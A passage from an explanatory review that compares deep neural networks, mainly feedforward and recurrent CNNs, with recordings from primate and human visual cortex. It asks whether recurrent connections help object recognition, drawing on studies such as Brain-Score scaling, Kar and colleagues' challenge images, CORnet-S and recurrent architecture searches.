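The maps also suggested a reason. The IT neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that tend to appear near faces. But in very accurate networks, the units that best matched these neurons responded strongly to the background. The background can help predict an ImageNet label, so a network may gain accuracy by relying on features that matter less to a monkey.

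#### Comparing the evidence for a rise and a fall

Gokce and colleagues report that alignment still rises with accuracy among their more accurate networks. The correlation is 0.67 for networks trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for those trained on EcoSet.

But their group of accurate networks starts at 40%, far below the 70% where Linsley and colleagues place the turning point. If alignment rises between 40% and 70% and then stays flat or falls slightly, the correlation over the whole range can still be strongly positive. So this result doesn't rule out a decline among the most accurate networks.

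The two groups also tested different networks. Gokce and colleagues based their correlations on networks they trained on at most 1.4 million images, with only a few training recipes. The networks on Brain-Score come from many groups, and Linsley and colleagues' other collection covers a decade of computer vision, including models trained on huge amounts of internet data. Newer recipes might encourage features that IT doesn't use. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Gokce and colleagues also tested 12 large public models, some trained on up to 2.2 billion images, and found that they levelled off along the same curve.

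How the groups summarised the scores may matter just as much. Gokce and colleagues averaged over many brain areas and all eight datasets, then correlated that average with accuracy across all the networks in the range. Linsley and colleagues looked only at IT, and on Brain-Score they drew their trend through the best-scoring networks at each level of accuracy. The best scores can fall while the average rises, for example if there are fewer very poor networks at high accuracy. Linsley and colleagues also used a rank correlation on their new recordings, which measures how well the model predicts the order of the responses.

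The new recordings covered only 14 photographs per monkey, although each photograph provided many measurements. The recordings came from patches of IT that respond selectively to faces, which are not an ImageNet category. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results, but point to the similar decline on Brain-Score's data.

The plateau is well supported, because both groups find that large gains in accuracy no longer bring large gains in alignment. The decline is less certain and may be limited to IT and to certain kinds of public models. One could test the decline by scoring only networks above 70% accuracy, on all the datasets, with both groups' methods.

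Networks went from mediocre to superhuman accuracy on ImageNet without becoming much more like IT, so copying the brain more closely was evidently not the only way to improve them. It might still have taken fewer resources, but these comparisons don't measure that.

#### Changing the training instead of the wiring

The 2023 study also tested a way to reverse the decline. In an online game, people had marked the parts of about 200,000 photographs that they considered important for recognising the object. The researchers trained six networks on ImageNet with an extra penalty when the parts of an image that influenced a network's decision differed from those people had marked.

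These networks predicted the IT neurons significantly better than any of the 135 others. They used standard architectures, mostly CNNs, and only their training had changed. Linsley and colleagues concluded that the mismatch in architecture is a much smaller problem for modelling visual cortex than the usual training methods and data.

This is good evidence that feedforward wiring was not what limited the earlier networks. But the improved networks still explained only 50% to 60% of the variance, so it doesn't show that feedforward wiring is enough. The comparison also didn't include versions of the same networks with recurrence added, so it can't tell us whether recurrence would have helped as much.

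### Auditory cortex and mouse visual cortex

The approach also works for hearing. The traditional model of auditory cortex, the spectrotemporal filter model, predicts a neural response from a weighted sum of the sound's energy at different frequencies and moments. The review *The application of eXplainable artificial intelligence in studying cognition* describes a hierarchical network that predicted responses better, both in primary auditory cortex and in the areas beyond it. But the spectrotemporal model is a fairly weak baseline because it has only one stage of filtering. The comparison therefore shows that several nonlinear stages are useful, but not whether recurrence would add anything.

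According to Linsley and colleagues, networks trained from scratch on recordings, without a recognition task, can predict the responses of neurons in the early visual cortex of mice. Researchers have used such networks to control the activity of neurons and to study how the surroundings of a stimulus change the response to it. However, a network trained directly on recordings gives no evidence that the recorded area developed for recognising objects, whereas the 2014 result at least suggested this for IT.

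### What a linear readout can show

Predicting IT this well is an achievement, because raw pixels and simple edge detectors did much worse on the 2014 data. But a good score doesn't establish that the network and IT use the same mechanism, as a small example shows.

Suppose one network has two units with activities a and b, and another has units that compute a + b and a − b. If a neuron's response is 3a + b, a readout from the first network needs the weights 3 and 1. A readout from the second needs 2 and 1, because 2(a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b. Both networks predict the neuron perfectly, though no unit in one behaves like any unit in the other. (In practice, readouts penalise large weights, so the scores might differ slightly.)

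Similarly, a loop and its unrolled copy would get identical scores if the readout used only the final value.

Some readouts are also very large. The linear readouts in the comparison by Gokce and colleagues had 230 million weights on average. The penalty on large weights keeps them from simply memorising the responses, but turning the network's activity into a prediction still involves a lot of fitting.

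#### Very different networks get similar scores

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, tested how much scores depend on the network. They compared nine CNNs with 8 to 201 layers and about 1 million to 138 million weights. The brain data were fMRI scans of 24 people looking at 62 images.

The researchers compared patterns of similarity instead of predicting each measurement separately. If two images produce similar activity in human IT, they should also produce similar activity in the network. The researchers then adjusted the weights of the network's features to improve the match and tested the result on different people and images.

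Training on object recognition increased the explained variance by 57%, and fitting to the brain data increased it by a further 124%. After both steps, all nine networks predicted the brain data equally well. Storrs and colleagues suggest that the networks' shared features, such as many layers of local filters, mattered more than their differences.

All nine networks were feedforward, and 62 images may be too few to tell them apart. But Gokce and colleagues found a similar convergence with far more images, and their networks included transformers and a recurrent CNN. Since the score hardly distinguishes a CNN from a transformer, it is unlikely to show whether the brain's loops are essential.

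*System identification of neural systems* (2023) checked the method by testing whether prediction scores could identify the architecture of an artificial network, where the right answer is known. The scores did so reasonably well under unrealistically ideal conditions, but the results varied with the network and the images. AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, predicted the brain's responses at least as well as its own.

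That comparison makes a moderate score hard to interpret. If even the correct architecture can't score much higher, a CNN's imperfect score doesn't necessarily mean that its wiring is wrong, and matching the correct architecture's score doesn't show that its wiring is right. The paper recommends more natural images and recordings from more neurons, and suggests designing images for which rival architectures make different predictions.

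Even the match between early layers and early areas is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may partly reflect how researchers build and train their networks. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on fMRI responses from V1 to V4, without a recognition task. A network with a separate branch for each area could predict the responses without learning a hierarchy like a standard CNN's.

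#### What the averages leave out

Most of these comparisons also discard the time course of the responses. Gokce and colleagues list this as a limitation of their 2026 study. They also list its use of still images, since recurrence may matter more for video.

Recurrence could also matter for only some images, in which case averaging over thousands of others would hide most of the benefit. A fairer test would use the images that feedforward networks get wrong and track the neurons' responses over time.

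## Images that monkeys recognise only after a delay

In 2012, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust described rapid recognition as largely feedforward. Kar and colleagues, including DiCarlo, set out to disprove a strict version of that idea in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical* (2019). They reasoned that if loops help with rapid recognition, they should help most with images that primates recognise easily but feedforward CNNs do not. Information about what those images show should also take longer to appear in IT, because a signal needs time to go round a loop.

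### Finding the images

The researchers assembled 1,320 pictures, 132 for each of ten objects, including a bear, a chair and a plane. Most showed a computer-generated object on a random background, and 200 were ordinary photographs. Some of the objects were partly hidden, deformed or missing a part.

Two monkeys saw each picture for 100 milliseconds. After another 100 milliseconds of blank screen, two objects appeared, and the monkey looked at the one it had just seen. Online, 88 people did the same task. The researchers also tested AlexNet, the 2012 CNN, by training linear classifiers on the activity of its second-to-last layer.

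Each image's score is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well a subject tells one object from the others and corrects for a habit of favouring one answer. It is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after both are converted into standard deviations. Suppose a monkey chooses the bear on 84% of the trials where that is correct and on 16% of the trials where it is wrong. These rates are one standard deviation above and below the midpoint, so d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. A monkey that guesses scores 0.

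The researchers called an image a challenge image if the monkeys' score beat AlexNet's by at least 1.5, and a control image if the two scores were within 0.4 of each other. This gave 266 challenge images and 149 controls. The researchers could not see any property that distinguished the two groups. Monkeys were slightly slower on the challenge images, by 12 milliseconds, and people by 25.

The researchers chose these images because AlexNet failed to recognise them, but a better feedforward network might succeed. The images alone are therefore not evidence for loops. The timing of the brain's responses provides a separate test.

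### Timing the answer in IT

Kar and colleagues recorded from 424 sites in the IT cortex of the two monkeys, counting spikes in successive 10-millisecond slices. For each slice, they trained linear classifiers to identify the object from activity across all the sites, then tested them on other images. The classifiers became more accurate as the response developed. For each image, the researchers noted when the classifiers' accuracy matched the monkeys', and called this the image's object solution time.

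For two control pictures of bears, the solution times were 122 and 135 milliseconds. For two challenge pictures of bears, they were 152 and 190. Over the full sets, the median was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images. IT eventually reached the monkeys' accuracy on about 91% of the challenge images, but it typically took about 30 milliseconds longer than on control images.

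The delay seems to reflect extra processing rather than, for example, the eye passing on the challenge images more slowly. IT started responding to both groups at practically the same time, 0.17 milliseconds apart, and responses in V4 showed no significant delay either. When the researchers equalised low-level properties of the images, such as brightness, a gap of about 24 milliseconds remained.

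The gap also appeared when the monkeys simply looked at the pictures without doing the task. It was about 28 milliseconds then, and about 34 in older recordings from two untrained monkeys. The delay therefore seems to arise automatically.

Object size, distance from the centre of gaze, and whether something hid part of the object each predicted an image's solution time only weakly. The gap between the monkeys' score and AlexNet's was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.44. This suggests that the extra processing isn't only for a special case such as filling in hidden parts.

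The extra 30 milliseconds are enough for signals to pass through at least two more stages of the ventral stream. The recordings could not show where this extra processing happens. Kar and colleagues considered loops within IT, feedback from IT to earlier visual areas, and loops through the prefrontal cortex or structures below the cortex.

#### How well AlexNet predicts early and late responses

The researchers then used a linear readout to predict the IT responses from AlexNet's activity. AlexNet explained 44.3% of the explainable variance between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds, when IT was identifying the objects in many of the challenge images.

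They fitted new readout weights for each time slice and corrected for noise, so the late responses seem to contain information that is hard to extract from AlexNet with a weighted sum.

However, the set of images also changed over time. At each time point, the researchers scored only the images that IT had not already solved, so later scores were based on a larger share of images that are difficult for AlexNet. AlexNet may represent those images poorly in general, which could account for some of the drop.

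### Interrupting the extra processing

Backward masking is one way to test whether late processing matters. A meaningless pattern replaces the image soon after the image appears. Researchers usually interpret this as letting the first wave of signals through but disrupting the recurrent processing that follows.

In another experiment, Kar and colleagues showed each image for between 34 and 267 milliseconds before the mask. When the image lasted 67 milliseconds, the monkeys' d′ was 0.81 lower for challenge images than for control images. At 267 milliseconds, the difference had disappeared. So the monkeys could recognise the challenge images, but they needed more time before the mask appeared.

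Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) also timed these effects in people, by combining masking with EEG and fMRI. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, they report effects at about 100 milliseconds in early visual cortex, and at about 175 and 300 milliseconds in the lateral occipital cortex, a higher area that responds to objects.

A mask could disrupt any slow process, though, including a slow feedforward one. Silencing a source of feedback is a more direct test.

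#### Silencing the prefrontal cortex

The ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, is a major source of feedback to IT. In *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, Kar and DiCarlo (2021) used a drug to temporarily silence this region in monkeys while recording from IT.

According to Dunnhofer and colleagues' summary of the results, early responses in IT were largely unchanged, but late ones became weaker. For images in which the object can normally be identified from IT activity early, at around 90 to 120 milliseconds, the researchers could still identify it about as well as before. For images that normally take around 150 to 180 milliseconds, the late activity became less informative. Kar and DiCarlo report that the monkeys' IT activity and behaviour both became more like those of feedforward models.

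This is much better evidence than the delay alone, because the researchers changed the circuit and saw the predicted effect. The drug did not weaken IT in general, since that would have affected the early responses too. The monkey's brain seems to use input from the prefrontal cortex to recognise some objects in a fraction of a second.

The experiment does not establish what that input contains. It could be a refined guess about the object, based on what IT has already sent forward, or a more general signal, such as attention, that matters more for difficult images. The prefrontal cortex could also receive visual information by another route and pass it on to IT, which would make the prefrontal cortex an extra stage on a longer path rather than part of a loop. The first possibility is closest to the argument that recurrence is a better algorithm for vision.

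### Changing responses in the human brain

In *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of recurrence in people. They used MEG to record brain activity from 15 people viewing 92 images of faces, bodies and other objects. In each of three groups of visual areas, they measured how much the response differed between each pair of images at each moment. The groups were early (V1 to V3), intermediate, and high-level, which included human IT.

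The distinction between animate and inanimate things peaked at about 160 milliseconds in the high-level areas but not until about 260 in the intermediate areas. This order suggests feedback, as does the order of responses to illusory contours. The past activity of one region also helped to predict the later activity of another in both directions, with the forward influence emerging at around 70 milliseconds and the backward influence peaking later.

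They then trained CNNs to reproduce these changing patterns. Some had lateral and feedback connections. The others were feedforward except that each unit had a connection to itself, which allowed its activity to build up over time. Both kinds had the same number of layers, and the feedforward networks had larger filters to make the number of weights roughly equal.

One test followed the average difference between the responses to all pairs of images as it rose and fell over time. The correlations between the networks and new MEG data were:

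| Brain region | Recurrent network | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|
| Early (V1 to V3) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Intermediate | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| High-level | 0.97 | 0.47 |

These numbers describe a single averaged curve for each region, which is easier to match than the full pattern of differences between images. But the recurrent networks also matched the full patterns better and were better at predicting fMRI data from the same people. They classified more of the test images correctly too, 73.9% compared with about 64%.

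The word "required" in the title is stronger than this comparison supports. A recurrent network that runs for several steps performs more operations in succession than a feedforward network with the same number of layers. The experiment shows that adding loops helps when depth and the number of weights stay the same, but not that a deeper feedforward network trained on the same brain data would have failed. The recurrent networks did outperform AlexNet and the deeper VGG16, but those were standard computer vision models not trained to match the MEG signals.

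#### The first wave

Kar and colleagues treat the first part of the IT response as mostly feedforward, which fits AlexNet's better score there. In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) argue that even this part is more complicated than a single sweep.

The researchers showed two macaques 1,000 photographs from 100 categories while recording from V1, V4 and IT. They mainly used local field potentials, which reflect the combined electrical activity of many cells near an electrode. They then tested when V4 activity improved predictions of IT activity beyond those based on IT's own past. V4 activity at 46 milliseconds helped to predict IT activity at 74, and V4 activity at around 80 milliseconds helped to predict IT activity at about 120.

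These two phases also carried different information. In a comparison with an 18-layer ResNet trained to classify images, the earlier signal resembled the network's early layers, which represent simple visual features, while the later one resembled its deeper layers. Both phases fall within the period that researchers often average into one number.

Anthes and colleagues measured how much this averaging loses. They averaged IT activity from 70 to 170 milliseconds, the window Yamins and colleagues used in 2014. A linear classifier identified the correct category from this average 24.6% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. A small recurrent network that read 20 successive slices of the activity reached 42.5%.

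Most of the recurrent network's improvement came from how the activity unfolded over time, rather than from the network being a more powerful classifier. It reached only 25.4% when it received the average, and 30% when the researchers shuffled the order of the slices during training.

This is a serious problem for scores based on averages. It is weaker evidence about the first wave, because the recurrent network used activity up to 240 milliseconds, which is ample time for feedback to arrive. A classifier can also use information that the monkey's brain ignores.

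A response could also change over time without a loop, if faster feedforward pathways deliver coarse information first and slower ones deliver finer information later. Anthes and colleagues think recurrent connections are the likely cause, but say that experiments that intervene in the circuit would need to confirm this.

### Moving images

When a picture is still, any change in the response must come from the visual system. In everyday life the image changes too, and the ventral stream responds to more than object identity. Dunnhofer and colleagues describe recordings from macaques watching 300-millisecond videos of moving objects. The direction of motion was easier to read from IT than from V4. Electrically stimulating IT made the monkeys worse at judging speed, so IT seems to contribute to motion perception.

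Another test compared IT with artificial networks. The researchers trained a classifier to read the direction of motion from responses to natural videos, then tested it on videos that kept the motion but removed any stable appearance, leaving no recognisable object to follow from frame to frame.

The classifier still performed better than chance (50%) with IT activity, but it fell to chance with most of the artificial networks. These included networks designed for video, such as the object tracker SAM-2, even though the classifier had been accurate with SAM-2 when appearance cues were present. These networks had apparently learned to represent motion in a way that depends on the moving object's appearance.

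Current networks clearly differ from IT here, but a lack of recurrent connections cannot fully explain the difference, because the recurrent networks in the comparison failed too. Dunnhofer and colleagues point out that the ventral stream receives signals from the middle temporal area, which specialises in motion and belongs to a separate visual pathway. Most video networks have no close equivalent. They also learn from different tasks and videos from those a monkey grows up with, so changing the training might be enough to remove the difference.

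### Whether more layers would do

The silencing experiment makes it very likely that a monkey needs feedback for some of its late responses. A machine might not need feedback, because a loop that runs for a few steps can be unrolled into a few more layers. If the extra 30 milliseconds allow time for about two stages of processing, deeper CNNs should do better on the challenge images and predict the late responses more accurately.

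Kar and colleagues compared three networks with eight layers, including AlexNet, with four that had more than 20. The deeper networks explained 5.8 percentage points more of the variance in the late IT responses. They also failed on fewer images, with about 80 to 120 challenge images each, compared with 266 for AlexNet under the same definition.

The images that the deeper networks still failed to recognise had even longer solution times in IT than the original challenge images. This would be expected if the added layers performed some, but not all, of the computation that recurrence performs in the brain. Kar and colleagues speculate that by stacking layers, computer vision researchers had partly approximated something that the brain does more efficiently with recurrence. A small recurrent CNN also predicted the late responses better than the eight-layer networks did.

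The deeper networks were also newer than AlexNet and had other design improvements, so the extra layers may not have caused the whole gain.

In *A critical test of deep convolutional neural networks' ability*, Loke, Seijdel and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of depth better by using one family of networks. They trained ten ResNets at each of five depths (4, 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers) and compared them with EEG recordings from people identifying objects on plain or complex backgrounds. Each of the 480 images appeared once with a mask and once without.

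The networks with at least 10 layers explained more of the brain activity than the shallower ones, but only when there was no mask. Their advantage appeared after about 98 milliseconds and was greatest at around 200. Extra layers therefore helped to explain the part of the response that masking is supposed to disrupt, which is good evidence that depth can partly substitute for recurrence.

But all the networks remained far below the noise ceiling. Loke and colleagues suggest that a ResNet imitates only one kind of recurrence, in which each step adds more excitation. Cortical loops can also inhibit a response or multiply it. An unrolled network could include those operations too, so this would be a limitation of ResNets, not of feedforward networks in general.

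For AI, recognising the object matters more than reproducing the brain's activity along the way. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) tested recognition with images that should favour recurrence. They altered the images in 16 ways, by hiding or deleting parts of objects, adding cluttered backgrounds, or scrambling the images. People saw each image for 50 milliseconds. Masking reduced their accuracy on the harder versions but had no significant effect on the easier ones, so the harder versions probably needed extra processing in the brain.

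The researchers then gave the same task to 15 networks, some feedforward and others with lateral connections, feedback connections or both. Larger networks were more accurate, and the correlation between size and accuracy was higher for the hard images (0.75) than for the easy ones (0.55). Recurrence made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the number of weights. The most accurate network was the purely feedforward VGG16, which was about 10% more accurate than the others on average. It was also one of the largest, with 110 million weights, while the smallest network had 4.5 million.

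Fifteen networks are too few to rule out a modest benefit from recurrence, especially when they differ in so many other ways. But Maniquet and colleagues also built two deeper feedforward networks, each with about as many weights as a recurrent network from the same family. The feedforward and recurrent networks of similar size differed little in accuracy. The recurrent ones reused their weights over five steps, so they probably needed more computation.

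## Convolutional networks with recurrent connections added

If recurrent connections help a monkey recognise difficult images, they might help a CNN too. Several groups have added them, and most report that the network improved. However, the added connections have their own weights, and running a loop for several steps takes more computation. More weights or more computation would probably improve an ordinary CNN as well, so the results depend heavily on which feedforward network is used for comparison.

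### How the connections work

In an ordinary CNN, a layer's activity depends only on the layer below it. Lateral connections add the layer's own activity from the previous step, and feedback connections add the activity of a later layer:

h(t, n) = φ( B ∗ h(t, n − 1) + L ∗ h(t − 1, n) + F ∗ h(t − 1, n + 1) + c )

Here h(t, n) is the activity of layer n at step t, and B, L and F are the filters for the forward, lateral and feedback connections. The asterisk stands for sliding a filter over the grid, c is a constant learned in training, and φ is the nonlinearity. Without the L and F terms, this is an ordinary convolutional layer.

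Suppose three neighbouring units detect pieces of a horizontal line, and the middle piece is faint, so their forward inputs are 1, 0.2 and 1. Each unit also has a lateral connection of weight 0.4 from each neighbour. At the first step, each unit's activity equals its forward input. At the next step, the middle unit's activity rises to 0.2 + 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 1. With inactive neighbours, it would stay at 0.2, so these lateral connections strengthen a faint edge only where it continues a line.

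In *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy* (2020), Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues used this equation without the feedback term. A signal in their networks crosses all the layers in one time step. In *Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System* (2018), Nayebi, Bear and colleagues used a similar rule with feedback, but a signal took one time step, representing 10 milliseconds, to cross each layer. Signals therefore take time to travel up the layers as well as down, as they do in cortex.

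### Equal size or equal computation

Spoerer and colleagues began with a feedforward CNN of seven convolutional layers and added lateral connections to each layer, which raised the number of weights from 11.0 million to 28.9 million. To separate the effect of the lateral connections from the effect of size, they also built three larger feedforward versions, one with larger filters, one with more filters and one with more layers. The version with more layers matches the recurrent network most closely, because it has a second forward layer wherever the recurrent network has a set of lateral filters of the same shape.

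| Network | Weights | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on EcoSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.0 million | 58.4% | 64.3% |
| Larger filters | 39.8 million | 56.5% | 62.8% |
| More filters | 40.0 million | 60.3% | 66.5% |
| More layers | 28.9 million | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Lateral connections | 28.9 million | 64.4% | 70.0% |

The recurrent network beat the deeper one by 1.7 percentage points on ImageNet and 1.6 on EcoSet, with the same number of weights. But it does between seven and eight times as many operations per image, because it runs for eight steps. The deeper network applies each layer's filters once, while the recurrent network applies its forward filters eight times and its lateral filters seven times (the first step has no earlier activity to use). The same is true in training, because Spoerer and colleagues scored the network's answer at every step.

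They also built a feedforward network that matched the recurrent one in computation, by unrolling the recurrent network and giving each step separate weights. The unrolled network needed 212.7 million weights and was more accurate than the recurrent one.

So the recurrent connections helped when the two networks had equal numbers of weights, but not when they did equal amounts of computation. The second comparison matters more for the cost of training an AI system.

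#### Stopping early on easy images

A trained recurrent network doesn't have to run all its steps on every image. Spoerer and colleagues let theirs stop when it was confident enough, which they measured by the entropy of its answer. Entropy is low when most of the probability is on one category. With two categories, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90%–10% split has about 0.47 bits, and complete certainty has 0.

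A strict threshold makes the network slower and more accurate. When the researchers chose thresholds so that the recurrent network used, on average, as much computation as each feedforward control, accuracy was about the same. The only significant difference was on ImageNet, where the original network scored 58.4% and the recurrent one 57.7%. When run for a fixed number of steps, the recurrent network was somewhat less accurate than the deeper network for a similar amount of computation. Sharing weights therefore seems to have reduced accuracy, and the computation saved on easy images made up for it.

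This comparison favours the recurrent network in one respect, since only that network could stop early. A feedforward network can also stop early if it has classifiers at several depths. Stopping early saves computation when the trained network is in use, but not during training.

The researchers then compared the network's stopping times with the reaction times of twenty people, who judged whether each of 96 pictures showed something animate. The recurrent network trained on EcoSet predicted people's reaction times for each picture better than any feedforward network did, including the much larger unrolled one. This supports loops as a model of human vision, but the networks also had different readouts. The recurrent networks' readout could accumulate evidence from step to step, whereas the feedforward networks had a separate readout at each depth. Even with random, untrained weights, the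 recurrent network did at least as well as every feedforward network, so some of its advantage must come from the readout or the general design rather than from what the loops had learned.

### CORnet-S

CORnet-S is the recurrent CNN that appeared in the scaling studies of neural alignment. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues designed it with one stage for each main area of the ventral stream (*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, 2019). The V1 stage is feedforward, the V2 and IT stages each process their input twice, and the V4 stage processes its input four times. A simple classifier predicts the object's category from the output of IT.

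There is no feedback between areas. Within an area, each pass after the first takes only the previous pass's output as input, so the recurrence is over depth, as in a looped transformer. Each area finishes all its passes before the next area starts. Spoerer and colleagues point out that if cortex worked this way, extra processing in an early area should delay the start of the response in later ones. The recordings by Kar and colleagues showed no such delay in IT.

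CORnet-S reached 73.1% accuracy on ImageNet, higher than other networks of similar depth. Kubilius and colleagues give its depth as 15 layers, but they count each repeated layer once. With the repeats, an image passes through at least 30 layers. The network has 52.9 million weights. ResNet-34, a feedforward network with 34 layers and 21.8 million weights, also reached 73.1% when Nayebi and colleagues trained it. On these figures, the loops in CORnet-S saved neither weights nor processing steps.

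#### Its score against the brain

CORnet-S also had the highest Brain-Score of the networks that Kubilius and colleagues tested, at 0.471. At the time, this score was the average of four tests: predicting responses in V4 and in IT, matching human errors, and matching when IT identifies the object in each image. On the timing test, the network's times had a correlation of 0.25 with the monkeys' times. CORnet-S had only two time steps in IT, one for the first 150 milliseconds and one for everything later.

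Kubilius and colleagues gave every feedforward network a zero on the timing test because its output doesn't change over time. The test therefore added about 0.06 (0.25 divided by four) to CORnet-S's overall score, and feedforward networks could not earn any of this. When the researchers left the test out, they made the weaker claim that CORnet-S was one of the top models.

The researchers also varied parts of the design to see which mattered. Having at least a few repeats in each area was the most important factor for the rest of the Brain-Score, but adding more repeats than CORnet-S already had did not help. This suggests that the repeats contributed something, but removing them also leaves a network that does fewer operations in a row. A comparison with a network that has separate weights for each pass would show whether the loop or the extra processing was responsible, but the study did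 not include one. The researchers also used the same training settings for every variant and acknowledge that better settings might have reduced the differences.

#### Learning from little data

In the 2026 scaling study by Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, CORnet-S, a somewhat more brain-like design, led in neural alignment when training images were scarce. This is the most interesting result for the argument about AI because the original complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum was that AI needs far more data than people do.

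One possible reason is that repeating the same weights is an inductive bias. The network starts with the assumption that one operation is useful several times in a row, so it doesn't have to learn this from examples. The advantage might also come from other features of the design, such as its wide layers. It cannot come just from having few weights to learn, because CORnet-S has more than twice as many as ResNet-34. Training CORnet-S and its unrolled copy on the same small dataset would be a good way to test whether repeating the weights helps.

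The lead disappeared as the data grew, as one would expect of an inductive bias, because a network with enough examples can learn the same regularity without it. The result also concerns alignment with neurons rather than task performance. It gives companies that train on very large datasets little reason to expect a faster route to better AI, though it may matter more where data are expensive.

### Searching through recurrent designs

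CORnet-S was one hand-built design, and in 2018 Nayebi and colleagues used a computer search to look for a better one. They first added standard recurrent units, including LSTMs, to a small six-layer CNN. This raised ImageNet accuracy a little, but making the feedforward network wider or deeper raised it more, with fewer weights.

To hold the number of weights exactly constant, they also trained a copy of each recurrent network that ran only long enough to use every connection at least once. If the loops matter, the full version should do better than this copy, but with the standard recurrent units it was not much better. The small gain had come from the extra weights and would probably have appeared without any loop.

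Nayebi and colleagues suspected that standard units lacked one of two useful properties. One is gating, as in an LSTM, and the other is bypassing, which lets the input reach the next layer unchanged on the first step, as the shortcuts in a ResNet do. They designed a unit with both properties, and it clearly outperformed its short version and the feedforward baseline. A separate search for better LSTM designs and training settings did not find an LSTM that matched it.

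#### What the search found

They then searched for recurrent designs to add to a deeper network based on the 18-layer ResNet. The search could change the connections within a layer, the feedback between layers, and the training settings. At first it sampled designs at random, and more than 80% of these either did no better than chance or became numerically unstable. Over about 7,000 further designs, it increasingly sampled ones similar to those that had worked, and the best accuracy rose by more than 15 percentage points.

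The successful designs combined gating with bypassing and used a few particular feedback connections, but most of the possible feedback connections between layers lowered accuracy. Overall, most ways of making a CNN recurrent made it worse or failed to improve it.

The researchers fully trained a typical design from late in the search, not the best one. It reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet with 15.5 million weights, close to ResNet-34's 73.1% with 21.8 million. The network was more accurate when it ran for longer, which shows that the loops contributed. This is the best evidence among these studies that well-chosen recurrence can replace some layers and reduce the number of weights.

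However, finding this saving took a lot of computation. The search trained 7,000 designs for five passes through the data each, which is as many passes as about 390 complete trainings of 90 passes, though on smaller images. ResNet-34 was a standard design, used here without a comparable search. Searches have also produced successful feedforward designs. PNASNet, one of the feedforward networks that Kubilius and colleagues tested, came from such a search and reached 82.9%, though it ranked only 13th on Brain-Score.

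#### Comparing the networks with neurons

Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *Goal-Driven Recurrent Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream*, compared these networks with recordings from V4 and IT. They used the harder test, in which the readout weights stay fixed over time. Except for one from the random phase of the search, the recurrent networks predicted early responses about as well as the feedforward network did, and late responses better.

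Part of this advantage depended on how long the pictures were shown. The monkeys saw each picture for 100 milliseconds, and the networks received it for the same length of time. A feedforward network's response stops shortly after the picture disappears, so it cannot predict later responses. When Nayebi and colleagues kept the picture in view for only the feedforward network, it predicted the late responses slightly better than the best recurrent networks, although it did worse on the early ones.

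When they fitted a new readout for every 10-millisecond slice, predictions became less accurate at later times for the recurrent network and for feedforward networks of all depths, up to 152 layers. The feedforward network predicted one monkey's IT about as well as another monkey's IT did, at both early and late times. Some of what remains unexplained may therefore be particular to each animal rather than a sign that the model needs recurrent connections. This makes the decline that Kar and colleagues saw in AlexNet's late predictions harder to interpret.

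The timing test separated the networks better. Nayebi and colleagues tested feedforward networks more fairly than Kubilius and colleagues had, by treating successive layers as successive moments. Most of the recurrent networks still matched IT's solution times better than even the 152-layer ResNet did, though the best correlations were only about 0.24. But after the researchers used IT data to fit a linear transformation of each network's features, some shallower feedforward networks did as well as the recurrent ones.

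Nayebi and colleagues conclude that recurrence lets the ventral stream recognise objects well with a limited number of neurons. The recurrent networks with high accuracy and few units matched the solution times best. Their typical design had 1.3 million units, compared with 1.6 million for ResNet-34. This supports the idea that recurrence saves space in the brain, though saving space matters much less on a chip.

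### Recurrence and size in other comparisons

The networks above come from a few groups that each designed their own controls. *Recurrent issues with deep neural networks of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of their 2025 study, compared 13 networks on the same difficult images. These included two feedforward VGG networks, CORnet-S and its relatives, and the family that Spoerer and colleagues developed.

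The networks with more recurrence were usually more accurate than the feedforward versions they came from, but they were also larger. For example, adding feedback to the simplest CORnet increased its number of weights from 1.5 million to 11.5 million. As in the later study, accuracy rose with size (a correlation of 0.74) and the feedforward VGG16 was the most accurate. Larger networks were also more similar to people in which kinds of distortion were difficult for them (a correlation of 0.83).

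Adding loops almost always added weights too, so this study could not separate the effect of recurrence from the effect of size. However, the recurrent networks were less like people in how they confused categories with one another than the feedforward versions from the same families were, and size doesn't seem to explain that difference. If loops made these networks process difficult images more like a brain, we would expect their mistakes to be more like people's.

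Park, Zhang and Choe (2025), in *Incorporating Visual Cortical Lateral Connection Properties into CNN*, compared feedforward and recurrent networks with the same number of weights. The feedforward network had two convolutional layers. In the recurrent version, the second set of filters became lateral connections, which the network applied repeatedly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 56.3% with one loop and to 58.6% with five.

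That is a large gain from the same number of weights, but the version with five loops needs more than five times as many multiplications in its convolutional layers. Park and colleagues note that unrolling more loops is equivalent to adding layers, which usually helps. The networks were deliberately tiny. On another dataset of natural images, five loops did worse than three, scoring 80.0% compared with 81.6%.

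### Following a contour

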